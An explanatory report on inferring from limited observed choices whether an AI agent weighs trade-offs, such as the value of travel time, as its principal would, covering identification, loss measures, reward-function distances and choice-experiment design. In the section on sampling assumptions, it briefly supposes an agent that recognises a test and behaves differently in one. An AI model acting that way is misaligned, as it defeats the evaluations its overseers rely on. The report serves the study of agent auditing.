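# Estimating how well an AI agent's preferences match its principal's from limited observations

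## Principals, AI agents and the logic of inferring preferences from choices

An AI system that makes decisions for someone has to settle trade-offs that its instructions leave open, such as how much extra to pay for a faster delivery or how much risk to accept for a higher return. In economic terms, the person or organisation it decides for is the principal, and the system is the agent. The principal usually sees only some of the agent's choices and wants to infer from them whether the agent weighs things as the principal would. Econometricians have worked for decades on half of this problem, inferring what human shoppers, commuters and workers care about from what they choose. Each of their methods rests on assumptions about the chooser and the sample, and it is not obvious that those assumptions hold for a trained AI system.

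### A flight-booking agent

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) describes a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may choose an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would hate but did not rule out, and the ticket may be nonrefundable.

A stripped-down version of the case is enough to show most of the difficulties. Suppose a flight has only two features, a price and a duration, and the principal values an hour of travel time at $40. To the principal, the full cost of a flight is then

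price + $40 × hours.

Suppose the agent chooses as if it used the same formula with some other number, *v*, in place of $40, and the principal does not know *v*. This number is a preference parameter, which describes how a chooser trades one thing against another, here in dollars per hour saved.

A single booking puts a bound on the agent's *v*. Flight A costs $620 and takes 14 hours; flight B costs $500 and takes 18. Choosing A means paying $120 to save four hours, so the pair's break-even rate is $30 per hour. The principal, whose *v* is $40, would take A, because its full cost is $1,180 and B's is $1,220. If the agent also takes A, its *v* is at least $30. If it takes B, its *v* is at most $30. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference: choosing one option over another puts a bound on how the chooser weighs the two. If the agent takes A and on the next trip declines to pay $250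 to save five hours, its *v* lies between $30 and $50. That range includes the principal's $40, but also other values, such as $32.

The usual reason for finding *v*, rather than just counting how often the agent books the flight the principal would have booked, is that a count describes only the choices behind it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that its records hold little evidence of what buyers would do under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues inferred the buyers' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other taxes. A principal has the same problem when fares double or an airline opens a new non-stop route. *XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about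 language models, that a high rate of agreement with people does not show whether the model and people give the same weight to the same considerations.

### Delegation as a principal-agent problem

A principal-agent problem arises when a principal delegates a task to an agent who may have different aims and who knows or does things the principal cannot observe. Economists call these hidden information, which includes the agent's *v*, and hidden action.

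Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, find the closest parallel in incomplete contracts. No employment contract lists every contingency, and no scoring rule that a developer writes for an AI system covers every case. So although the systems are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Ellis and Huang put more of the blame on the principal, arguing that even an agent with no preferences of its own can go wrong because people struggle to say what they want. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2025), found that people vary a good deal in how well they can instruct an AI agent to serve their aims, and they warn of a "specification hazard". Both problems arise with an instruction like "book me something sensible". It doesn't specify the value of an hour, so the agent uses its own default. As Buchanan and Foster (2026) observe in *The Innate Economic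 Preferences of Language Models*, the delegated choice then implements the model's objective instead of the principal's.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that even a principal who could observe an agent's internal states could not be sure of inferring its intent from them, which is a reason not to rely on reading *v* from those states. Internal access does help with a narrower task. For models whose developers have published the weights, Buchanan and Foster read off the score the model gives each option instead of reconstructing it from repeated choices. But they did this for answers one token long (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and they leave open whether the same scores govern a model that deliberates first, as a booking agent may well do.

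### Identification, estimation and sampling error

The question of identification is whether the principal would know *v* after watching the agent choose between flights forever. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces the term to a 1949 article by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who wanted to separate the problem that finite samples vary from the problem that some questions stay open however many observations one has.

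*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) gives a general definition of identification. Let φ stand for everything that unlimited data of the available kind would reveal, and θ for the parameter of interest. The data identify θ if, given the model, only one value of θ is compatible with φ. Two values compatible with the same φ are observationally equivalent, and the identified set contains every value compatible with φ. For the booking agent, θ is *v*, and φ is the share of times the agent takes the faster flight, for each kind of pair it meets.

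Now suppose that every pair it meets has a break-even rate of either $10 or $60 per hour saved, and consider two hypotheses:

- The agent values an hour at $40, as the principal does.
- The agent values an hour at $15.

Under both, the agent pays for speed at $10 an hour and refuses at $60. No number of further bookings of the same sort would distinguish the two, and the identified set would still run from $10 to $60. Manski notes that only a different kind of data or a stronger assumption can help. Here, a single pair with a break-even rate of $30 would distinguish them. So would assuming that the agent shares the principal's value until a booking contradicts it, though that assumes the thing in question.

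Estimation means computing a value from the available data. It is easy to confuse with identification because an estimation routine returns a number whether or not the data determine the value. A routine that reported the midpoint of the bounds would give $35 both for the agent that values an hour at $40 and for the one that values it at $15. Lewbel therefore puts the study of identification logically before estimation.

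Sampling error is the third notion, and the most familiar. An AI agent offered the same two flights repeatedly may not always choose the same one. If it chooses the faster flight in 70% of all possible runs, ten independent runs could easily show it choosing that flight five or nine times. The standard error, which measures the typical gap between the observed rate and the true rate, is about 14 percentage points for ten runs. It falls to about 5 points with a hundred runs and to under half a point with ten thousand.

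This last problem is often easier to solve for AI agents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts econometricians, who mostly work with existing records, with researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), who own their simulators and can generate millions of trials at almost no cost. A principal testing a booking agent is closer to the second group. The agent can choose between ten thousand invented pairs of flights overnight, which no human traveller would sit through. However, extra runs cannot help the principal distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same answers.

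### How developers make the agents

Developers build current agents in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts text well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* puts the text used for that model at more than 10 trillion tokens. Hadfield and Koh point out that such text includes economics textbooks and accounts of how people behave with money. A pretrained network can presumably imitate both thrifty and impatient travellers.

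Post-training then favours some of these behaviours over others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes post-training meant to make an assistant's behaviour fit a written constitution, and mentions paid workers whose tasks include "preference selection". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Broadly, in reinforcement learning the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm changes the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

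The score is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the principal wants. A developer might score a booking agent on whether the purchase went through, whether the fare stayed under budget, and whether a rater who saw the receipt approved. Receipts show the fare prominently, but a rater could easily overlook a nine-hour layover. An agent shaped by such scores could end up choosing as if an hour were worth $15, though nobody intended that, or it could end up near $40 because the raters happened to be careful. The principal can't tell which from the scoring rule alone, and so has a reason to look at the agent's choices.

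People describe agents like this as adaptive, and they can mean three different things, which matter differently for estimation.

They may mean that past training shaped the weights. If the weights then stay fixed while the agent works, *v* (supposing it exists) does not change while the principal measures it.

They may mean that the agent adjusts within a context, the text in front of it at a given moment. For example, after a principal complains about a layover, the agent might book a faster trip later in the same conversation. Buchanan and Foster explain that instructions in the context leave the weights unchanged and have an effect only as long as the context lasts, whereas fine-tuning (further training on a narrower objective) alters the weights that generate the choices. An estimate of *v* from one context may therefore be wrong for another, even if the agent's weights haven't changed.

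Or they may mean that the developer retrains the agent between versions, possibly on records of its earlier choices. The product name can stay the same when the model changes. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for previously launched models may come from later versions and differ from the figures at launch. The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* research agenda notes a difference from most of the economic literature, which is that a developer can modify an AI's utility function in response to what the AI has done.

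None of this requires the agent to want anything. Saying that it values an hour at $25 may only mean that, over a wide range of flight pairs, it chooses as a traveller who valued an hour at $25 would. The evidence is mixed on whether its choices are consistent enough for even that description. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models behaved much like textbook economic agents, and other work disputing that the models have stable preferences. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios. The models ranked the portfolios fairly consistently, but the strength of the preference could shift with where an option appeared in the list.

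### Four assumptions

Lewbel remarks that identification always requires a model, meaning assumptions about the behaviour that produces the data and about how the analyst collects the data. Inferring a value of *v* that is useful to the principal from the agent's bookings requires four such assumptions.

1. *The chooser has a stable preference.* The same *v* must lie behind the agent's choices whether the faster flight comes first or second on the page, and whether the fare is in dollars or euros. If the agent tends to take whatever comes first when two flights are close, a fitted *v* is an average over page layouts.

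2. *The analyst knows how preference leads to choice, noise and beliefs included.* In the standard theory, as Rawat and Rust explain, a chooser who optimises would generally pick the same option every time in the same situation. Econometricians account for the variation they see by supposing that the chooser observes things the analyst does not, such as a baggage fee. Beliefs are harder. An agent that values an hour at $40 and trusts the timetable makes the same choices as one that values an hour at $80 and expects only half of any advertised time saving to materialise. No pair of advertised prices and durations separates these two, however cleverly the principal picks it.

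3. *The observed choices include cases on which rival hypotheses disagree.* Pairs at $10 and $60 an hour fail this test for an agent whose value might be $15 or $40. The limit may lie in the world as well as in the design. Lewbel observes that an experiment run at various temperatures is informative only about temperatures the experimenter can reach, and a principal who studies real bookings learns only about trade-offs that airlines offer.

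4. *The sample represents the use that matters, and observation does not alter it.* Lewbel recalls Abraham Wald's wartime analysis of damage to aircraft, in which the only planes available for inspection were those that had survived attack, so that a naive reading of the damage would have misled. A principal who reviews only the bookings that drew a complaint has a similar problem. So does one who tests the agent on weekend trips and then lets it book long-haul travel for a whole company, or whose agent can recognise a test and behaves differently in one.

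With an AI agent, the last two are hard to satisfy together. The principal can invent flight pairs with break-even rates of $30, $35, $40 and $45 an hour, exactly the cases where the hypotheses predict different choices. But a long run of two-flight menus with evenly spaced rates looks little like a real search for a ticket, and pairs that separate the hypotheses better are likely to look more artificial.

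## Choosing a measure of alignment and measuring the principal

Before collecting any choices, a principal has to decide what counts as a good match, because different measures can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Every measure also requires the principal's own preferences as a benchmark. The flight example assumed the principal values an hour at $40, but a real principal has to estimate that number too.

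### Agreement and loss

The easiest measure to compute is the rate of agreement:

agreement rate = bookings where the agent took the flight the principal would have taken ÷ all bookings.

The agreement rate requires no theory of preferences and is good for routine monitoring, since a sudden drop suggests that something about the agent or the flights has changed. But a trivial disagreement lowers the rate as much as a disastrous one.

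The principal's expected loss takes the stakes into account. It is the average, over bookings, of what the principal forgoes:

loss on a booking = full cost of the agent's flight − full cost of the flight the principal would have taken,

where the full cost is still price + $40 × hours.

An agent that agrees with its principal more often can still cost the principal more. Suppose agent A disagrees with the principal on 5% of bookings and each disagreement costs the principal $4, for an average loss of $0.20 per booking. Agent B disagrees on only 1% of bookings, but each disagreement costs $2,000, for an average loss of $20, a hundred times as much. A's mistakes are near-ties, such as choosing a flight with a full cost of $1,184 when the best one came to $1,180. B might be buying $2,600 tickets when a $600 flight takes just as long.

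Another measure is the difference in trade-offs, the agent's *v* minus the principal's, in dollars per hour, which limits how much a mistake can cost. If a faster flight saves *h* hours at a break-even rate of *r* dollars per hour, the principal gains (40 − *r*) × *h* by taking it. An agent with a different *v* makes the opposite choice only when *r* lies between *v* and 40, so a mistake costs at most the gap between *v* and 40, times *h*. An agent that values an hour at $15 could lose $2,000 on one booking only if the two flights differed by at least 80 hours. Agent B's problem is therefore probably something other than its value of time, such as misreading fares.

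The expected loss also grows faster than the gap. Suppose break-even rates range evenly from $0 to $80 and the faster flight always saves four hours. An agent with a *v* of $32 then disagrees with the principal on 10% of bookings and loses $1.60 per booking on average. An agent with a *v* of $16, three times as far from the principal's $40, disagrees on 30% and loses $14.40, nine times as much.

The difference in trade-offs better predicts what happens when fares or routes change, and its sign shows which way to correct the agent. The expected loss bears more directly on whether to delegate, but it holds only for the mix of trips it was averaged over, and it is hard to estimate when mistakes are rare. A principal who checks 100 of B's bookings has a 37% chance of seeing no mistakes. Someone who could not afford a single $2,000 error may care more about the worst-case loss than the average.

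### The weight on the principal's payoff

An agent may have a payoff of its own that conflicts with the principal's. A booking site's agent, for instance, might steer customers towards airlines that pay the site a commission. In that case the quantity of interest is the weight α in

agent's utility = its own payoff + α × the principal's payoff.

Economists have estimated this weight for doctors, who act for their patients but also earn money from treating them. *Economics of Healthcare Provider Altruism* (Galizzi, Godager and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential 1986 model by Ellis and McGuire, in which α is the profit a doctor would give up for one more unit of patient benefit. In that model, an insurer gets the efficient amount of care by reimbursing a share 1 − α of the treatment's cost, on top of a fixed payment. A doctor with an α of 0.7 should have 30% of costs reimbursed, and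 one with an α of 1 should get only the fixed payment.

The best-known estimates come from a laboratory experiment reported in *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour* (Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen, 2011), in which 42 medical students in Bonn played the role of physician. For each of 15 imaginary patients, a student chose between 0 and 10 units of medical service. The screen showed the student's profit and the patient's benefit, both in money, at every quantity. Students kept their profits, and the benefits, enough to fund about nine cataract operations, went to a charity that treats eye patients. Twenty students earned a fee per service, so they could usually profit by overtreating. The other 22 received a fixed 12 units of experimental currency per patient and bore the cost of each service, which made undertreating more profitable.

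Each choice bounds α, much as a booking bounds *v*. Under the fixed payment, providing a fifth service lowered the student's profit by 0.9 units. If that service added, say, 1.5 units to the patient's benefit, a student who provided it would have an α of at least 0.6, and one who stopped at four would have an α of at most 0.6.

The best quantity for the patients averaged 5 services. Students who earned fees provided 6.6 on average, and those on the fixed payment provided 4.4. Only six of the 42 students chose the patient's best quantity every time, but the patients lost about 10% of their possible benefit under fees and 13% under the fixed payment. As with agent A, perfect agreement was rare and the loss was fairly small.

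In *Profit or Patients' Health Benefit?* (2011; journal version 2013), Godager and Wiesen estimated α from these choices by fitting a random utility model, in which a chooser takes the option with the highest sum of systematic utility and random noise. α is the fitted coefficient on patient benefit divided by the one on profit. According to Galizzi and colleagues, almost all the students put some positive weight on the patient. About 44% weighted the patient's benefit above their own profit, 29% weighted the two equally, and 26% put profit first. These shares are rough because there were only 42 students, so 26% is 11 people, and each made only 15 choices.

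Later work suggests that α is not a fixed trait. *Physician altruism under the change from pure payment system to mixed payment* reports an experiment in which the mean estimated weight was 0.82 under a pure payment scheme and 0.74 under a mixed one, though people who ranked high under one scheme tended to rank high under the other. *Custom-made health-care* classifies about half of the physicians in its experiment as profit maximisers, which suggests much less altruism than Godager and Wiesen found.

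The weight also depends on which payoff the analyst measures. Galizzi and colleagues report that Crea and colleagues studied more than 11 million Finnish statin prescriptions and found an altruism effect close to zero and strong evidence of habit. That study measured whether doctors cared about patients' out-of-pocket costs, and doctors may care much more about patients' health.

The measure is also harder to apply to an AI agent. The Bonn experimenters knew each student's profit because they set it, but nobody pays a language model, so the analyst has to guess which payoff competes with the principal's. If the guess is wrong, the estimated α means little. The measure is therefore most useful where the conflict is explicit, as with a commission.

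### Distances between reward functions

The final measure is the distance between the principal's reward function and the agent's. Researchers in reinforcement learning use reward functions to describe preferences over sequences of actions. Booking a trip, for example, can involve searching, holding a fare, waiting for a better one and paying. A reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. A policy is a rule for choosing the action at each step.

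*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason for comparing rewards as well as behaviour. Suppose the principal prefers a non-stop flight to a short layover, and a short layover to an overnight one. The agent also likes non-stop flights best but prefers the overnight layover to the short one. The two agree whenever a non-stop flight is available, but if the airline cancels it, the agent books the overnight layover, which is the principal's least favourite option.

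A useful distance between two reward functions must stay the same when all the rewards in either function are multiplied by a positive number. Subtracting one function from the other doesn't meet this requirement. If the functions give the same rewards, one in dollars and the other in cents, the difference is large even though the behaviour is identical. If both functions contain only tiny numbers, the difference is tiny even when one is the negative of the other, so that what is best by one is worst by the other.

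The measure must also stay the same under potential shaping, a way of changing rewards in reinforcement learning. For example, a developer might give a booking agent points for reaching the payment page and take them back if it leaves. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from situation s to situation s′, where Φ gives each situation a score and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. Over a long sequence, the additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting point, so the best policy is the same with or without them.

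Gleave and colleagues' measure is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and has two steps. The first replaces each reward function with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over random situations S and S′ and random actions A. Shaping that raises the reward for entering a situation lowers the reward for leaving it by a matching amount, and the added terms make the two cancel. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen range of steps, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

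EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Correlation does not change with units, so measuring in dollars or cents gives the same result. The distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

One-off bookings need no correction for shaping, so the distance depends only on the correlation. Suppose that flight prices have a standard deviation of $100, durations have a standard deviation of four hours, and the two are uncorrelated. If the principal values an hour at $40, the distance is 0.05 for an agent that values it at $32 and 0.23 for one that values it at $15. If the standard deviation of durations is only one hour, the distance for the $15 agent falls to 0.12, because time then has less influence on which flight is best. A distance therefore means little without knowing how much the flights vary in price and duration.

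Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the principal's loss, which they call regret. If the agent follows the best policy for its own rewards, the principal's loss is at most

16 × K × (size of the principal's rewards) × (EPIC distance) ÷ (1 − γ).

K is large if the coverage distribution gives little weight to steps that the best policies take. If coverage is adequate, the loss goes to zero as the distance does, even in untested environments. But the bound can be very loose. With 32 situations, four actions, uniform coverage and a γ of 0.95, K could be as high as 4,096, which would make the bound about 1.3 million times the product of the reward size and the distance.

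*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) raises the more basic objection that EPIC's bound compares the loss with the size of the reward numbers, when it should compare it with how much the choice of policy could gain or lose. A reward function can contain huge numbers that no policy affects, and even a serious loss looks small compared with them. The paper also proves that two reward functions can have a positive EPIC distance even though they rank all policies identically in every environment.

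Their alternative, STARC (for Standardised Reward Comparison), is a family of measures that take into account which steps are possible in the environment. Each measure first removes shaping and any differences in how a reward is split among an action's possible outcomes that leave the average unchanged. It then divides each reward function by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. In a one-off choice, this means treating each person's utilities as an arrow and comparing only the directions.

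Skalse and colleagues proved two things about every measure in the family. Suppose the principal switches from one policy to another that the agent's rewards rank at least as high. The principal's loss is then at most

U × (principal's best possible total − worst possible total) × (STARC distance),

for some constant U. There is also always some switch of this kind that costs at least a smaller constant times the same product. Within a given environment, then, a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. The environment has to stay fixed because, as Gleave and colleagues note, no distance can guarantee a minimum loss in all of them. If a route has only one flight, every policy books it and nobody loses anything.

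The proofs assume finitely many situations and actions, and they do not show that U is small. In simulations on 49,152 pairs of reward functions, a standard STARC measure had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates in larger settings can be poor. In a simulated reaching task with continuous movement, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with a shaped version of itself and estimated a distance of about 0.9, when the true distance was 0. The estimate for a completely opposite reward function was 1.7, so the ranking was right although the numbers were too high.

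These distances are good for checking a learned reward function before training an agent on it. They are harder to apply to a finished agent because nobody has written down its reward function, and many reward functions can yield the same behaviour.

### Estimating the principal's preferences

A principal can either describe a preference or reveal it through choices. Ellis and Huang compared the two in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent to make similar choices for them, and then chose from 13 new pairs. They could look at their earlier choices while writing, and real money depended on the results. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a person's first 13 choices and another copy the written instructions, and counted how often each copy correctly predicted the new choices.

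| What the predictor had | Share of new choices it matched |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

As few as two choices worked as well as the written instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs that test for known departures from the standard theory of choice under risk. Two easy choices raised the rate to only 68%. Lopsided pairs of flights are uninformative for the same reason.

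The gap of three percentage points is a difference in agreement rates, which don't account for the stakes. On the easy pairs, where one lottery was clearly better or had a much higher expected value, the agent with the choices matched 99% and the agent with the instructions 95%. Mistakes on these pairs are likely to cause the largest losses, so the two agents may differ more in losses than the overall agreement rates suggest.

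Past choices worked better than instructions for 46% of people and worse for 28%, with ties for the rest. When Ellis and Huang asked people to pick one of the two agents, 56% of those for whom one agent was better picked that agent, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A principal would do better to test both methods on a few held-back choices than to trust an impression.

Past choices may not always be the right benchmark. Ellis and Huang note that choices and stated preferences may diverge when people favour the present too heavily, and that the principal's true preference may then be uncertain. A traveller who always books the cheap flight and always regrets it during the layover chooses as if their time were worth little, but might reasonably want an agent to place a higher value on it. No estimation method can settle which value the agent should use.

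With data on both the agent and the principal, the analyst can fit the same statistical model to each and compare the weights. Qi and colleagues did this with the American Time Use Survey, which records how people spend their day. They gave five language models the age, sex, race, education and income of 4,307 respondents and asked how such a person would divide 24 hours between work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else. They then estimated how each characteristic shifts time between activities, separately for the respondents and for each language model.

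The comparison used two measures, cosine similarity and mean absolute difference. Cosine similarity measures whether two sets of weights point in the same direction and, like EPIC and STARC, does not change when all the weights are multiplied by a positive number. The mean absolute difference does depend on the size of the weights, so it can mix a difference in priorities with a difference in noise. By mean absolute difference, Claude 3.7 came closest to the human weights (0.094) and Qwen 2.5 was furthest away (0.189). All five models are now old, and their ranking is less interesting than details such as how leisure time varied by race. Among real people, Black respondents spent more time on leisure, relative to other activities, than white respondents did (a coefficient of 0.164), whereas GPT-4o's answers implied slightly less (−0.053).

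Differences between the models and people were hard to fix even after they were identified. When Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 research papers on race and time use, the models' cosine similarity to the human weights for Black respondents rose only slightly, from −0.83 to −0.78 for GPT-4o and from −0.77 to −0.67 for DeepSeek-V3.

There are reasons to be cautious about the weights. Qi and colleagues set the weights for "other activities" to zero as a reference point, but under their printed formula, nobody would then spend any time on those activities. Respondents averaged 349 minutes a day on them, so the fitted model presumably has a different form. The weights also describe how time use varies across a population, so to find out whether an agent shares one traveller's value of time, a principal needs repeated choices from that traveller at varying prices and durations.

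## Designing the observations and deciding how many are needed

In real bookings, certain features often occur together. Non-stop flights usually cost more and may also leave at better times, so an agent that keeps choosing them could be paying for the shorter trip or for the departure time. Economists avoid this problem with a choice experiment, in which they invent the options and decide how the features vary.

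### Which flights to offer

The simplest design varies each feature independently of the others. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) did this with hotel rooms in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*. They combined five prices with six other features, such as the view and the cancellation policy, to make all 480 possible rooms. They paired the rooms at random and asked language models to choose a room for a user from each of the 240 pairs. Expensive rooms were as likely to face the city as the harbour, so the researchers could estimate what each model would pay for a harbour view separately from the effects of the other features.

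Even with independent variation, a question may not separate two candidate values of *v*, such as $20 and $40 an hour. An agent with either value would decline to pay $100 to save one hour, but only the agent with a *v* of $40 would pay $30.

The same is true when the agent's choices are noisy. Suppose the chance that it pays *r* dollars to save one hour is

1 ÷ (1 + e^((r − v) / 10)),

an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% where *r* equals *v*. At $30, the agent takes the faster flight 27% of the time if its *v* is $20 and 73% of the time if its *v* is $40. The majority choice in nine runs would point to the right value about 93% of the time. At $100, the principal could expect 0.3 acceptances in a thousand runs under one value and 2.5 under the other.

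Making the options about equally attractive is called utility balance. *Discrete Choice and Competitive Reactions* (2026) lists it among four principles of choice design, along with varying features independently, showing each feature level equally often, and avoiding options that share levels. These principles can conflict. *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation* (2024) explains that designs with fully independent features are ideal for linear models but generally inefficient for choice models. "Efficient" designs instead use the questions expected to give the smallest standard errors. This requires guessing the preference before measuring it, and Bayesian versions use a range of plausible values instead of a single guess.

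The range of prices on offer can also influence the estimate. Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, asked GPT-4o to rank 13 driving routes that differed in cost, travel time and whether there were trucks on the road. They repeated the exercise with six sets of costs and the same travel times. For a woman in her twenties with a degree, earning $25 an hour and travelling on business, their fitted equations imply these values:

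| Average price of a saved hour among the routes | Implied value of an hour |
|---|---|
| $6.60 | $8 |
| $9.70 | $11 |
| $19.40 | $20 |
| $29.10 | $28 |
| $38.80 | $34 |
| $48.50 | $43 |

Yan and colleagues note that people's estimated values also rise with the prices they see, and count this as a similarity between GPT-4o and human travellers. For a principal, it is a problem. Each estimate is close to the average price on offer, so the result of a single experiment would have depended about as much on the prices offered as on the model's preferences. A principal should therefore run the experiment with at least two price ranges, say $10 to $50 an hour and $30 to $90, and check whether *v* stays the same.

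### Order, wording and checks

The analyst should also randomise which flight comes first and, separately, which one carries the label "A". Reusens and colleagues dropped from their analysis four smaller models that tended to pick the first room whatever its features. For the rest, they ran every pair a second time with the rooms swapped.

Wording is harder to randomise. The hotel descriptions covered club access at greater length than anything else, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers cut those details, the amount Llama 3.3 70B would pay for club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Some of that drop may be reasonable, since a club with free breakfast is worth more than an unspecified one. But a flight experiment that describes the legroom in two sentences and the layover in two words could easily produce a low estimate of how much the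 agent values time.

A few questions should include an obviously wrong answer, such as a flight that costs more and takes longer than the alternative. The answers provide almost no information about *v*, but an agent that picks the dominated option may be misreading the fares. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, a tutorial on choice experiments, suggests also repeating a question and excluding both kinds of check from the main analysis. It adds that a different answer the second time is consistent with random utility theory, which allows for noise.

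Noise can also produce an occasional failure on a dominated pair. *Understanding the Impact of Different Modes of Information Provision*, a study of preferences for newborn screening, used its fitted choice model to predict how many people would fail. If *v* is $40, a flight that costs $20 more and takes an hour longer has a full cost $60 higher. Under the curve above, the agent would choose that flight about once in 400 runs, so two failures in 100 checks would be hard to attribute to noise.

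### An experiment on 17 shopping agents

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a randomised design in an online shop. They told agents built on 17 language models to add the better of two products, each open in a browser tab, to the cart. The two products came from the same category, with prices within 50% of each other and customer ratings within 10 percentage points. Software between the agent and the website either added one of ten lines, such as "This product is a best seller!", to the first or second product or left both unchanged.

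With 50 pairs of products, this made 1,500 combinations for each model. The researchers then repeated the experiment with new pairs whose ratings were equal, and again with the prices of those pairs also made equal. Altogether they ran more than 80,000 trials. For comparison, 30 people each made 50 choices from the original pairs.

This table gives the change, in percentage points, in the chance of choosing a product from the original pairs when it had each advantage:

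| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +89 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | +47 | +33 | +37 |
| GPT-5 | +17 | +62 | +25 | +13 |
| o4 Mini | +11 | +81 | +12 | +9 |
| People | +4 | +5 | +9 | +10 |

GPT-4.1 Nano almost always bought the first product it looked at. If the cheaper product had always come first, an analyst would have concluded that the model was extremely thrifty.

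The effects also depended on how else the products differed. The added line raised GPT-5's chance of choosing a product by 13 percentage points in the original pairs and by 53 points when ratings and prices were equal. A booking agent might likewise ignore an "only two seats left" notice when fares differ by $200 but be swayed by it when fares are nearly equal.

Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents were far more easily swayed than people. The gap is large, but the evidence about people is weak. Only the added line had a statistically significant effect on the 30 people, and a sample that small could miss sizeable effects of price and rating.

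Percentage points also mix how strongly a chooser prefers something with how consistently it acts on that preference. An agent that always picked the higher-rated product would score +100 even if it would pay only one cent more for the better rating. In a follow-up, the researchers found that small price differences were enough to shift the agents' choices and that larger ones added little. So the experiment is good evidence about which features affect the agents' choices, but it does not measure the rate at which they trade one feature for another.

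### How many observations are enough

Agent B from the earlier comparison made a $2,000 mistake on 1% of bookings. A principal who tests an agent like this and sees no mistakes can still estimate how high the true rate could be. If the mistake rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, the upper end of the 95% interval. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this "rule of three" for samples above 30 and warns against reading zero events as zero risk.

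After 300 flawless bookings, the failure rate could still be about 1%, as high as agent B's. To lower the upper limit on the average loss from $20 to $1 per booking, the principal would need about 6,000 flawless trials.

The rule requires independent trials. Suppose the 300 trials are really 50 questions, each in six paraphrases. If an agent that handles one wording correctly always handles the other five correctly too, the principal has learned 50 things. The upper limit is then 3/50, or 6%. In between, the usual correction is

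design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With six paraphrases and a ρ of 0.4, the design effect is 3, the effective sample is 100 and the upper limit is about 3%.

A ρ of 0.4 is realistic. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used six paraphrases per question and found that the correlation between them multiplied the variance by up to three. But a principal who has seen no failures cannot estimate ρ, because all the answers are the same. Counting questions and using the 6% is safer.

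Clustering also affects estimates of averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large, as if the test had about a ninth as many independent questions.

Repeating questions reduces only part of the variance in an average. That part comes from the agent answering the same question differently each time, and the rest comes from which questions the analyst happened to ask. In Miller's worked example, asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. After a few repeats, new flight pairs are a better use of the budget.

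A model's temperature controls the randomness of its output. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove the noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variance between questions. Reusens and colleagues used a temperature of zero, so their estimates may not hold for an assistant running at a higher one.

The right width for the interval also depends on what the principal wants to know. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the population of similar questions. Intervals for the population are wider because they include the uncertainty from which questions were sampled. A principal cares about future bookings, so the wider interval is the right one.

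### Letting earlier answers choose the next question

An auditor who chooses each question based on earlier answers needs fewer questions. Suppose *v* is somewhere between $0 and $80 and the agent's choices have no noise. An auditor using a fixed list of pairs spaced $5 apart needs 15 questions to place *v* within a $5 range. Starting at $40 and halving the remaining range each time takes four.

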